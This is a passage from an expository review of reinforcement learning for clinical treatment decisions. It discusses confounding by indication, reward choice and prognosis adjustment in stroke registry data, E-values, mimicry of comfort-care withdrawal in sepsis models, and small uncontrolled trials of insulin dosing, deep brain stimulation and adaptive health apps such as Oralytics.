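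Weighting can remove this distortion if the records show which cases are difficult, but often they show this only in part. A doctor may lower the ventilator's support because a patient is visibly recovering, and the policy may recommend the same because the patient's measurements have improved. Another patient may have equally good measurements but thick secretions that are not in the record, so the doctor keeps the support high and disagrees with the policy. The second patient will probably need the ventilator for longer. Following the policy would not make that patient recover like the first, and it might do harm.

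Agreement is also usually partial. A patient in the high-agreement group may have received the recommended settings only some of the time, with a doctor departing from them whenever they looked unsafe. That patient's outcome reflects the doctor's corrections as well as the recommended settings. A policy in use would make recommendations at every step, and its earlier choices would affect the patient's later condition. The recorded outcomes also cannot show how staff would respond to advice on a screen, which experiments with clinicians have examined for sepsis.

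A study that collects new data still has this problem if it measures agreement. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is the protocol for a prospective, multi-country study of the ventilator system that Yousuf and colleagues worked on. Its main measure is the share of time that the settings staff choose are within the ranges the system recommends. A high share would suggest that doctors find the ranges reasonable. But a system that always recommended what doctors already planned to do would get a perfect score without helping any patients.

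## Studies of confounding and of the choice of reward

The main doubts about OVISS and VentPilot concern confounding and, for OVISS, the points in the reward. A larger database or a more cautious algorithm does not remove either problem. Several recent studies have tried to measure how serious these problems are.

### When the sickest patients get the strongest treatment

Suppose a strong treatment prevents one death in five, lowering mortality from 50% to 40% among severely ill patients and from 10% to 8% among mildly ill ones. A hospital has 500 patients of each kind, and its doctors give it to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill.

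| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All patients | 500 | 168 (34%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The treatment helps both groups, yet in the bottom row it appears to almost double mortality. A program without data on severity would attribute deaths caused by the illness to the treatment, and would learn to withhold it. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* calls this confounding by indication, because the reason for prescribing a drug is linked to the outcome. The opposite error can occur when doctors withhold a treatment from patients they expect to die, because the treatment then appears to have saved patients who were never in much danger.

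Adjusting for a severity score helps only as far as the score is accurate. If the score puts a fifth of each group in the wrong category, the treatment still looks harmful in both categories. Mortality is 38% with treatment and 30% without among patients scored as severe, and 24% with treatment and 12% without among those scored as mild.

Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, simulated thousands of comparisons between treated and untreated patients on ventilators. One hypothetical treatment had a true odds ratio for death of 0.6, which lowered a typical patient's risk of death from 35% to 24%. When high-risk patients were about twice as likely as low-risk patients to receive it, an unadjusted analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.0, meaning no effect. When they were five times as likely, the odds ratio was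 1.6, so the treatment appeared to increase deaths.

The researchers then adjusted for scores of varying accuracy, measured as the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived. With an accuracy of 70% and the milder confounding, about half of the simulated studies of 1,000 patients found significant harm from a treatment that did nothing. In studies of 10,000 patients, that share rose quickly to 100% as the score became less accurate. Adding patients narrows the confidence interval without correcting the estimate, which matters for RL because its databases often hold tens of thousands of stays. An accuracy of 76% was generally enough to prevent the error, but large studies with strong confounding needed 85% in a population where doctors could predict deaths fairly well.

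Some researchers are trying to correct for risk that the records leave out. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulated a nine-hour treatment episode in which doctors treated high-risk patients more aggressively than low-risk ones in the same recorded state. Its corrected model of the patients was more accurate after the first steps. However, the researchers designed the hidden risk themselves, and a hospital would not know whether its own data met the method's assumptions.

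### A gain that disappeared in stroke records

Rhee, who works for the South Korean medical AI company JLK, found that severity can also distort a study through the reward. The data came from a national registry of ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted to 20 large hospitals after Korean guidelines changed in 2018.

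The program chose among six treatments. The most common, given to 59% of patients, was a pair of antiplatelet drugs, which stop blood cells from clumping. The others were an anticoagulant (which slows clotting in another way) with a statin (16%), one antiplatelet drug with a statin (15%), none of these drugs (6%), an anticoagulant alone (2.5%) and one antiplatelet drug alone (1.7%). Each patient had two decision points, one soon after the stroke and one at discharge.

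Most of the reward depended on the modified Rankin Scale score three months later, which measures disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). The standard version divided the score by six, made it negative, subtracted another 0.3 for death, and added 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. It also included a small term based on the severity of symptoms after 24 hours, but about 80% of records lacked that measurement.

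Rhee first tried five families of algorithm with the same reward: CQL, BCQ, IQL, behavioural cloning and the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next treatment from a patient's history and a target for the total reward. None showed an improvement on the doctors, and IQL did slightly worse. Rhee designed 14 rewards but used only CQL for the main comparison between them, so the other algorithms might have responded differently to the change of reward.

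With the standard reward, FQE estimated that CQL's policy improved on the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients whose symptoms became markedly worse within 72 hours, the estimated gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Both gains were tiny. Rhee takes one point on the Rankin scale, which corresponds to 0.167, as the smallest difference that matters to patients, and even the larger gain was only about 0.06 of a point.

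Other evaluation methods did worse. Importance sampling had an effective sample size of 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10<sup>14</sup>, although each patient had only two decisions. This happened mainly because the learned policy often recommended an anticoagulant alone for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, while doctors seldom prescribed one without a statin. The Q-values from training were 5 to 131 times as high as the FQE estimates, so using them would have made a gain of 0.0069 appear as anything from 0.03 to 0.90. A gain of 0.90 is more than five of the six points on the Rankin scale.

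### Subtracting the prognosis

A patient who arrives with a severe stroke will probably be disabled three months later under any of the six treatments. Rhee therefore trained a separate model to predict each patient's Rankin score from 743 measurements that excluded treatment, and it explained 70% of the variation. The new final reward was the predicted score minus the actual one, divided by six. The reward was +0.17 for a patient with a predicted score of 4 and an actual score of 3, and −0.17 for one with a predicted score of 1 and an actual score of 2. On the raw scale, the first patient's result would have ranked as worse, at −0.50 compared with −0.33.

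With this adjustment to the standard reward, the gain fell to 0.0033 (p = 0.132). To find out what had produced the larger gain of 0.0101, Rhee ran a factorial experiment, which varies two parts of the reward in combination:

| Final disability score | No penalty for early worsening | Raw penalty | Penalty adjusted for prognosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | +0.0069 | +0.0101 | |
| Adjusted for prognosis | +0.0033 | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

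Adjusting both parts left a gain of 0.0025 (p = 0.291). Adjusting only the final score lowered the estimate by 0.0167, which is 218.6% of the total fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025. The figure exceeds 100% because also adjusting the penalty raised the estimate by 0.0090, which could easily be chance. Rhee describes the experiment as comparing raw and adjusted penalties, but the average effects in the paper match the table's first two columns. Across those four results, adjusting the final score lowered the gain by 0.0101 on average (p = 0.001), with a much larger drop when the penalty was present. Rhee's explanation is that severe strokes lead to both early worsening and later disability, so the penalty counted severity a second time.

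The test works because treatment cannot change a prediction based on the patient's condition at admission. Subtracting that prediction lowers every policy's value by the same average amount, so the true gap between two policies stays the same. If FQE had fully accounted for severity, its estimate of the gap should hardly have changed.

The result is harder to interpret because Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and because the adjusted score also dropped the extra deduction for death and the bonus for near-complete recovery. With one combination of adjusted and raw parts, the learned policy scored significantly below the doctors, which suggests that mixing the two can itself distort the result. Rhee calls the adjustment a diagnostic stress test and does not present the remaining 0.0025 as the causal effect of the policy. The p-values come from 15 evaluations that shared training data,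 so they probably overstate the certainty of every result.

Several further analyses support the main conclusion. Among 35,744 patients with a Rankin score after one year, the gain was 0.0133 before adjustment and −0.0004 after it. A simpler method predicts each patient's outcome with and without a statin, without using RL. Its estimated benefit fell by 75% after adjustment, and by 90% among patients who had a realistic chance of either treatment. The adjustment may have removed some real benefit, but Rhee estimates that it removed no more than 27%. Correcting for a loss of that size would raise the gain from 0.0033 to only 0.0045.

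### Why the E-value raised no alarm

The E-value, which OVISS also reported, comes from a limit on how far an unrecorded factor can distort a risk ratio. Suppose the factor multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most $R_D$ and is at most $R_T$ times as common in one treatment group as in the other. It can then change the observed ratio by a factor of at most

$$B = \frac{R_T\,R_D}{R_T + R_D - 1}$$

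VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, apply this to a study in which babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed babies. If smoking quadrupled the risk and was twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, it could account for a factor of 1.6 at most, leaving a ratio of 2.4. If $R_T$ and $R_D$ both equal the E-value, $E$, and $B$ equals the observed ratio, $RR$, then $E^2 = RR\,(2E - 1)$. Solving for $E$ gives the formula used for OVISS. For a ratio of 3.9, $E$ is 7.26.

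Rhee's two apparent gains had E-values of 4.70 and 18.37. Rhee explains that the E-value concerns factors missing from the data, whereas stroke severity was in the data and affected the estimate through the reward. Even the second value, which seems high enough to rule out confounding by any plausible factor, therefore does not account for severity. VanderWeele and Ding likewise warn that the E-value covers only unrecorded confounding, and that errors from selection, measurement and missing data need separate attention.

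The way Rhee calculated the E-value is a further reason. An E-value requires a risk ratio, but Rhee's gain was a difference between two scores. Rhee divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential of the result, so the E-value depends on the precision of the estimate as well as its size. Under another assumption about the standard error, the E-value rises from 18.37 to 302. *Stable Marital Histories Predict Happiness and Health Across Educational Groups* uses the more usual conversion, $RR \approx e^{0.91d}$, where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations of the outcome. Rankin scores in the registry had a standard deviation of 1.7, or 0.28 on the reward scale, so the gain of 0.0101 is 0.036 standard deviations and the E-value is about 1.2. An E-value that low would have been a warning, because it means that even a weak unrecorded factor could explain the gain. Rhee acknowledges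 that the conversion based on the standard error is non-standard and probably gives too high a value.

### The pattern that remained

One finding in the stroke data could still be useful. The simpler method estimated that statins had 4.6 times as much effect on disability after severe strokes as after mild ones. The Q-values from training showed a similar ratio of 3.4, though their absolute size was unreliable.

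This is a reason to run a trial that separates patients by severity, and only a trial could confirm the difference. About 90% of patients took a statin, so the records contain few comparable patients who did not. The gradient also disappeared when Rhee looked at further strokes instead of disability. Hospitals whose doctors disagreed more with the policy at first seemed to have more to gain from it, but the correlation shrank from −0.50 to −0.03 once Rhee adjusted the reward.

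The registry covers large referral hospitals in one country that already follow guidelines closely, which leaves little room for a better policy. Of the 421 features in the state, 98.3% were practically identical at both decisions, so the problem was barely sequential. The lack of a gain in this study is therefore weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning could improve the dosing of drugs that staff adjust every hour. But the problem with the reward could arise in any study that scores its policy by an outcome that depends heavily on how ill patients were at the start.

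### Less pain, with and without survival

Disability at three months is also a proxy, a convenient measure that stands in for the real aim. Doctors prescribe antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants mainly to prevent another stroke, but Rhee found no significant reduction in further ischaemic strokes with any treatment it compared. Zhao gives other examples. A reward for short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge, and a reward for taking medicine does not depend on whether the medicine works.

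*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* tested how much the choice of reward changes a policy, using 47,144 stays by 30,087 adults in MIMIC-IV. Every hour, the program set continuous doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The first policy's reward depended only on pain. The second policy's reward also penalised death up to 30 days after discharge, with a penalty ten times that for the worst possible pain throughout a stay.

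On that scale, a rise of ten percentage points in the risk of death offsets complete relief from the worst pain. As in OVISS, discounting reduces the penalty for death because it comes late. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, death counts about four times as much as complete pain relief at the start of a week-long stay, instead of ten times as much.

The researchers then measured how closely doctors' doses in the test records agreed with each policy. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. But closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with higher mortality (a correlation of +0.119), while agreement with the second policy was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy favoured opioids and restricted propofol, while the second policy reduced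 opioids and used more propofol. Neither policy received diagnoses as input, so any information about frailty must have come from the measurements.

Adding survival to the reward clearly changed the drugs recommended for the frailest patients. Whether it made the policy safer is much less certain, because the correlations come from patients whose doctors chose their treatment. If doctors give large doses of opioids to keep dying patients comfortable, a policy rewarded for survival will learn to avoid those doses, and its recommendations will resemble the care of survivors, even if the opioids killed nobody. The researchers describe their results as associations and leave off-policy evaluation to later work.

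A reward based only on survival also has a drawback, because a single outcome gives little information about twenty decisions. In *medR*, a policy trained on mortality alone had the lowest return in both sepsis and ventilation. That paper recommends rewarding improvements in the patient's measurements, then using mortality to check whether the reward was a good one. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in 11,378 intensive care patients, used both kinds of reward. It scaled the intermediate rewards to a fraction of the reward for survival and compared fractions from 0 to 0.5. A fraction of 0.2 gave the largest estimated reduction in mortality, and higher fractions increasingly drew the policy away from improving survival.

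Researchers can also learn the reward from doctors' notes, as in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026). Treatment that departed from the resulting policy was linked to mortality about as strongly as treatment that departed from policies trained on mortality, and more strongly to slower recovery. This evidence has the same weakness as the sedation study.

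### Copying the care of dying patients

When doctors and families decide that further treatment is futile, staff may stop vasopressors and concentrate on comfort. The records then show a very sick patient's dose falling, often without giving the reason. Suppose doctors give a vasopressor dose of 0.35 to every patient with moderately raised lactate. At very high lactate, they increase the dose to 0.50 for 60% of patients and stop it for the 40% who are moving to comfort care, so the average dose is 0.30. A model that learns to predict the average will lower the dose as the patient gets worse, which no doctor trying to save the patient would do.

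Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, looked for this error in a Decision Transformer trained on MIMIC-III to imitate doctors' doses for sepsis. For each test patient, they set lactate to 15 different values, from very low to very high, and left all other measurements unchanged. As lactate rose, the recommended treatment fell by about 15%, then partly recovered at the most extreme values. A second model, which did not receive earlier doses as input, recommended about 10% more treatment as lactate rose.

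That test combined fluid and vasopressors in one number. Another test, in MIMIC-IV, covered vasopressors alone and compared a fall in blood pressure by itself with the same fall accompanied by a faster heart rate and rising lactate. The imitating model gave less vasopressor in the second case, although those patients would be in greater danger. This model had scored better on the usual measures, with an imitation error of 0.0098 against 0.0742 for the other model, and a slightly higher FQE value of 65.3 against 63.4.

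The records did not mark which patients had moved to comfort care, so the audit could not confirm copied withdrawal, though it is a plausible explanation. Changing lactate alone also creates combinations of measurements that few real patients have, and a network's response to them may be arbitrary. The lactate results come from one of five training runs. The second model differed in several ways. For example, its training rule counted errors on non-zero doses 21 times as heavily as errors on zero doses, which might by itself make it less likely to copy withdrawal. Ren and Liao regard the audit as a safety screen. A model that fails it needs investigation, but passing does not show that more patients would survive.

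### What to check before believing a gain

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist for studies of this kind, and Zhao gives broader advice. Together with the other studies, they suggest that a reader should look for the following:

- How the study measured severity, and how well that measure predicts death in the patients analysed. Sjoding and colleagues recommend reporting this accuracy for the study's own sample. The records should also identify patients in comfort care.
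- Whether each recorded action took place. Zhao points out that an entry may show an order that staff never carried out.
- How many patients support the estimate. Rhee's minimum effective sample size for importance sampling is 10% of the cohort, which would have been about 4,490 patients in the stroke study.
- Whether a separate method such as FQE confirms the gain. Rhee advises against relying on the Q-values from training if they are at least twice as high.
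- What happens under other rewards, including one based on survival alone and one with the baseline prognosis subtracted. Zhao considers this a primary analysis. If small changes in the weights lead to very different treatments, the researchers have not yet settled what the policy should achieve.
- How strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding recommend an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect as well as for the estimate.
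- Whether the policy was tested on later patients and at other hospitals, since a random split of the records hides changes in practice. Rhee's model trained on patients from before the 2018 guidelines matched only 65% of treatments given afterwards.
- Whether a simpler statistical method finds the same benefit, and how large the benefit is in units that matter to patients.
- Whether doses change in a medically sensible direction when one measurement gets worse.

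Rhee applied the checklist to three widely cited studies, including the original AI Clinician paper. None reported FQE or a similar model-based evaluation, and none adjusted its reward for prognosis. But the checklist is based on experience with a single registry, and its thresholds still need testing on other data.

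## Trials in which patients received the recommendations

Trials in which staff act on a policy's recommendations are rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline RL published from 2016 to 2026. Of these, 45 relied on records alone, two used a simulator, and three tested a policy on patients.

The three trials concerned insulin for type 2 diabetes, electrical stimulation of the brain for Parkinson's disease, and an exercise app for men with incontinence after prostate surgery. Together they had 36 patients, and none randomly assigned people to the policy or to usual care. No policy for sepsis or mechanical ventilation in the review had been used to treat a patient. The developers of a policy for warfarin, an anticoagulant whose dose doctors adjust after regular blood tests, used data from four large drug trials and tested the policy only on records, not on patients. The sponsor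 of a planned trial of warfarin dosing withdrew the trial before anyone had enrolled.

### Insulin on a diabetes ward

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Doctors usually adjust these doses over several days. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, and too much can cause hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose).

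The training data covered 119,941 days of treatment for 12,981 patients in Shanghai. Each day had seven time steps: before and after each meal, and at bedtime. RL-DITR consists of two neural networks, a patient model and a policy. The patient model compresses a patient's history into a hidden state and predicts how that state, the glucose level and the reward will change after a given dose. The policy chooses a dose between 1 and 40 units. During training, the patient model served as a simulator. The policy tried a dose, received the predicted result and chose the next dose.

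The training objective had three parts. Two favoured doses that led to good glucose levels in the recorded and simulated treatment. The third penalised distance from the dose the doctor had given, much as conservative offline algorithms do. To make a recommendation, the system plans a whole day of doses, keeping the ten most promising sequences at each step.

The reward for each glucose reading runs from −1 to 1. It is highest near 6 mmol/L, falls to about 0 at 10 mmol/L, the top of the target range, and is −1 for every reading below 3.9. A reading of 3.8, which a sugary drink would correct, therefore gets the same penalty as a reading of 2.0, which is an emergency. The patient model's predictions were also off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L in one test set and 2.3 in an external one, so a patient with a predicted level of 6.0 could easily be at 3.9, the threshold for hypoglycaemia.

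Wang and colleagues tested the system in stages before the trial:

- On the records of 40 patients, they compared its doses with those of 15 doctors, using the doses chosen by three specialists as the reference. The system differed from the reference by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones.
- In 40 cases from a hospital that had not supplied training data, specialists compared its plans with the treating doctors' plans without knowing which was which. They preferred the system's plan 64% of the time, and 66% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.
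- On the ward, doctors reviewed 40 live recommendations for 20 patients and used those they accepted. In a repeat review after at least two weeks of working with the system, they adopted 77.5%.

These stages measured experts' opinions of the doses, so they could identify recommendations that looked absurd but not ones that looked sensible and worked badly.

In 2022, the trial enrolled 16 adults with moderately to poorly controlled diabetes and followed each for up to five days. It excluded people with acute complications of diabetes and those due for surgery. A doctor chose the initial insulin regimen, then reviewed the system's recommendations twice a day and could reject any of them. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Patients ate standard meals at regular times, and their other diabetes drugs stayed the same. These restrictions removed much of the variation that makes insulin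 hard to dose at home.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Mean before meals | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Mean after meals | 12.3 | 9.7 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the trial defined as a reading below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode that required another person's help. Average glucose fell, and the time patients spent with low glucose did not clearly increase.

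### What the missing control group would have shown

Glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L, but the trial cannot show how much of this RL-DITR caused. The patients had been admitted to hospital to get their glucose under control. They ate regular meals, and a doctor reviewed their insulin twice a day. Their glucose would probably have fallen with any competent dosing.

The trial's sample size calculation supports this. Wang and colleagues used earlier studies and hospital data to estimate how glucose changes when clinicians adjust insulin themselves. They expected mean glucose to start at 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 mmol/L, almost exactly what happened with RL-DITR. The system may therefore have done about as well as doctors, but the trial gives no reason to think it did better. Matching doctors would still be useful if the system saved them time.

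A randomised control group would have had the same meals, attention and natural fluctuations, so researchers could attribute a difference between the groups to the dosing. Such a trial would need considerably more patients. If final glucose levels have a standard deviation of 2.4 mmol/L, as in this trial, detecting a difference of 1 mmol/L would require about 90 patients per group, and detecting a difference of 0.5 mmol/L would require about 360.

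The absence of severe hypoglycaemia among the 16 patients is also limited evidence of safety. If 17% of such patients would develop it within five days, a group of 16 would still have no cases about 5% of the time. Doctors rejected about one recommendation in ten, possibly including the most dangerous ones, so the trial tested the doctor and the system together. Treatment relied on seven finger-prick readings a day, the last at bedtime. A continuous sensor recorded glucose overnight, but its alarms were off and its readings did not influence treatment.

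### Brain stimulation, adjusted every two seconds

Deep brain stimulation can relieve the tremor and slow movement of Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. Clinicians set the strength of standard devices by trial and error, and the constant stimulation drains the battery and can impair speech. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, trained policies to vary the strength in four patients.

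The state was the last 20 seconds of a brain signal called beta activity, which tends to rise when symptoms are worse. Every two seconds, the policy chose a stimulation strength between zero and the level the clinicians had set, so it could never exceed a dose the patient already tolerated. The reward was −1 when beta activity was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, minus 0.3 times the chosen fraction of full strength. Over one step, full stimulation therefore had a higher expected reward than no stimulation only if it lowered the chance of high beta activity by more than 30 percentage points. The reward did not include tremor or the patient's own opinion, although the researchers measured both.

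Each patient visited the clinic monthly and tried two to four policies in supervised sessions of 5 to 20 minutes. Between visits, the researchers retrained the policies on all the data collected so far and used off-policy evaluation to choose which to test next. Some of the earliest data came from a controller that explored by picking strengths at random, but only above a minimum set for the patient's safety, so serious harm was unlikely.

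The researchers scheduled a session of standard stimulation between any two sessions with a learned policy, so they could compare each patient's results under the two treatments. Such a comparison is impossible with a course of treatment for sepsis. The learned policies used 20–55% less stimulation energy than standard stimulation in all four patients. In most comparisons, beta activity, hand movement, tremor and patient ratings did not differ significantly between the two.

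Gao and colleagues conclude that the policies worked as well as standard stimulation. The energy saving is convincing, but a non-significant difference does not establish equal benefit. To show equal benefit, they would have had to decide beforehand how much worsening was acceptable and collect enough data to rule out more. Each patient spent only three to four and a half hours in total on learned policies, so a moderate increase in tremor could have gone unnoticed. The sessions were also too short to show how patients would do at home over months.

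The study also tested off-policy evaluation against results in real patients, which is rarely done. For each patient, the researchers predicted the total reward of six policies and compared the predictions with what happened in the clinic. A learned model of the patient generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling did. This is encouraging for devices that can collect data from the same patient every month, which is not possible in an intensive care unit.

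### An exercise app after prostate surgery

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, tested an app that adjusts pelvic floor exercises, drinking and toilet schedules. They developed it using the bladder diaries of 150 patients, then gave it to 16 other men for three months. For example, if a man kept up his exercises but still leaked urine, the app might add 15 minutes of training, then reduce the increase to five minutes if he stopped completing his sessions. A clinician reviewed recommendations when the model was uncertain or the patient's condition was complicated.

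The median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day, and the amount of urine lost in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams. But 11 of the men had been operated on only one to three months earlier, and the rest within the previous six months. Continence can return gradually over as long as 24 months, according to *Efficacy of a Modular App-Based Pelvic Floor Muscle Training Program*. Many of these men would have improved over three months without the app, and because the trial had no control group, it cannot separate that recovery from the effect of the exercises. Fan and colleagues describe their results as exploratory.

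The reward depended on whether men completed their training, with penalties for abrupt changes. The researchers deliberately left out leakage because it responds slowly and differently in each patient. As a result, a policy could score well by recommending exercises that were easy to complete but did little good. It is also unclear whether the policy explored in patients. The paper describes learning entirely from past data, without such exploration, but also describes a rule that occasionally tries an action other than the one with the highest Q-value.

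### A random choice at every prompt

Frost and colleagues' review covers offline RL, so it leaves out health apps that learn while people use them. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues list trials of such apps for exercise, weight loss, taking medicines, pain, cannabis use and smoking. The pain study, published in 2022, compared treatments in a randomised trial.

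Many of these systems can be tested in a **micro-randomised trial**, which randomises each person at every decision, such as whether to send a prompt this evening, rather than only once as in an ordinary trial. Researchers then compare what people did soon after a prompt with what they did when no prompt came. Because prompts are sent at random, busy or stressful evenings are equally likely on both sides of the comparison, which removes the confounding that affects studies of hospital records.

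The app can use different probabilities in different states, as long as it records them. Analysts can then use importance sampling with probabilities they know exactly. Because a prompt sent with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, developers have a reason to keep the probabilities well away from 0 and 1. Limits of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, would keep every weight at or below 5. But the app would then have to send at least a fifth of the prompts that it expects to be useless.

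This design measures how a single prompt affects what happens next in people who all have the app. To find out whether the app improves health, researchers still need to compare them with people who do not have it.

### Thompson sampling, step by step

**Thompson sampling** is a way of exploring that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. For prompts, it works as follows:

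1. Start with a range of plausible values for the effect of a prompt, called the prior distribution.
2. When a decision is due, calculate the probability that the effect is above zero in the current state.
3. Send the prompt with that probability.
4. Record the reward and use it to update the range of plausible effects.

Suppose an app encourages people to brush their teeth for longer. Before the trial, its developers think the effect of a prompt is about as likely to be negative as positive, and describe it by a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The first prompt therefore goes out with a probability of 50%. After ten sessions, five with a prompt and five without, one person has brushed for 8 seconds longer on average after prompts. Brushing time varies from session to session with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, so this difference has a variance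 of 40²/5 + 40²/5 = 640. The updated mean weights the prior and the data by their precision:

$$m = \frac{0/100 + 8/640}{1/100 + 1/640} \approx 1.1$$

After ten sessions, the standard deviation has fallen only from 10 seconds to 9.3, so the app has learned almost nothing. The probability that prompts help this person is now about 55%, so the app sends the next one with a probability of 55%.

If 72 people had each provided ten such sessions, with the same average difference, the variance would be 640/72, or 8.9. The updated mean would be 7.3 seconds, and the probability that prompts help would be 99.5%. This is why developers are tempted to pool data, even though the pooled answer may be wrong for some of the people.

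### HeartSteps and Oralytics

HeartSteps, the walking app described earlier, uses a version of Thompson sampling. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed a trial of the app with 91 users. At five user-specific times each day, the app decided whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's current setting. It never sent one while the user was driving. The reward was based on physical activity after the decision. The developers expected the benefit of a suggestion to depend on the user's location, their engagement with the app, and how much their step count at that time of day had varied over the past week.

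Oralytics is an app designed to improve toothbrushing in people at risk of dental disease. Trella and colleagues recruited 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles for a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. Twice a day, in the hour before the person usually brushed, the app decided whether to send a prompt, making 140 decisions per person. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants, so the analysis covered 72 people and about 10,000 decisions.

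The state included the time of day, recent brushing, how many prompts the person had received over the past week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. The reward combined the quality of the next brushing session with an estimate of how a prompt now would affect later sessions. Including that estimate let the developers use a contextual bandit, a simple kind of RL that considers only the next reward. A bandit does not bootstrap, so its values cannot diverge the way Q-values can.

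Ordinary Thompson sampling can behave erratically when a prompt has almost no effect. With enough data, moving the estimated effect from just below zero to just above it can raise the probability of sending the prompt from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Oralytics replaced this sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that repeating the trial would be more likely to produce a similar policy.

All participants shared one model, which the system updated every Sunday. The developers expected people to respond differently but judged that 140 decisions per person would provide too little data, with too much noise, to fit separate models. After the trial, they tested this choice in 500 simulations of it, using models fitted to the 72 participants. Simulated brushing quality averaged 69.7 seconds per session with the shared model and 69.4 with separate ones, a difference with no obvious importance for dental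 health. The two approaches also performed almost equally for the people who brushed least well.

Pooling also complicates the statistics, because many standard methods assume that participants' data are independent. Gazi and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when one person's responses influence the prompts that others receive.

Researchers in a registered trial cannot keep repairing the algorithm by hand, because nobody could then say exactly which treatment they had tested. Oralytics therefore had three automatic fallbacks. Each morning it prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, so a phone that failed to receive a new schedule could use the old one. If the system could not build a schedule from the latest data, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. If new data were faulty or missing, it stored them but left them out of the weekly update.

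The trial needed all three safeguards. The central service failed on four days, each time affecting 23 or 24 people, whose phones kept using the earlier schedule. On three occasions, the system used random prompts for one to five people. Eight times, it excluded one person's data from learning. These are ordinary software failures, and any system that doses a drug would also need a way to handle them, but it could hardly choose doses at random.

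### Why learning about one person may not settle

The proofs that Q-learning converges assume that every action is tried infinitely often in every state, but an app has only a few months. If a prompt adds 8 seconds of brushing and sessions vary by 40 seconds, as in the example above, reliably detecting the effect in one person takes about 390 sessions with a prompt and 390 without. At two decisions a day, that is more than a year, and participants were in the Oralytics trial for ten weeks. Learning whether the effect differs between mornings and evenings would take even longer.

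People also change during the trial, so there may be no fixed answer for the algorithm to converge on. A person may welcome the first reminder to walk but ignore the fiftieth. Suppose the effect of a prompt falls steadily from 16 seconds on the first day to nothing on the last. An algorithm that weights all past sessions equally would estimate the effect at about 8 seconds when the trial ends, and would keep sending prompts that no longer work. Giving more weight to recent sessions would correct this but leave fewer data to average, so the estimate would fluctuate more.

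Developers can account for habituation, as Oralytics did by including recent prompts in the state. The HeartSteps team has gone further in planning a fifth deployment. In an early causal diagram that Gazi and colleagues reproduce, a walking suggestion affects both the user's engagement with the app and their commitment to being active. A policy based on this diagram could withhold a suggestion that would work today in order to keep the user interested next month.

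Early mistakes matter more when time is short. Gazi and colleagues warn that an algorithm with good long-run guarantees can still perform very badly while it has little data. If its choices in the first week annoy someone into deleting the app, it can't learn what that person would have liked.

### Was the personalisation real?

After a trial, developers can plot how the algorithm's estimate of a prompt's benefit to a particular person changed over time. Ghosh and colleagues show striking plots for two HeartSteps users. One user's estimate stayed above zero after the first few days, as if prompts always helped. The other's was mostly positive when recent step counts had been steady and mostly negative when they had varied. The app seems to have learned something different about each user.

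Such patterns can arise by chance. The algorithm chooses actions partly at random and uses the responses to choose later ones, so a few lucky responses early on can affect all its later choices. With 91 users, a pattern that chance produces 5% of the time would appear in about four or five of them.

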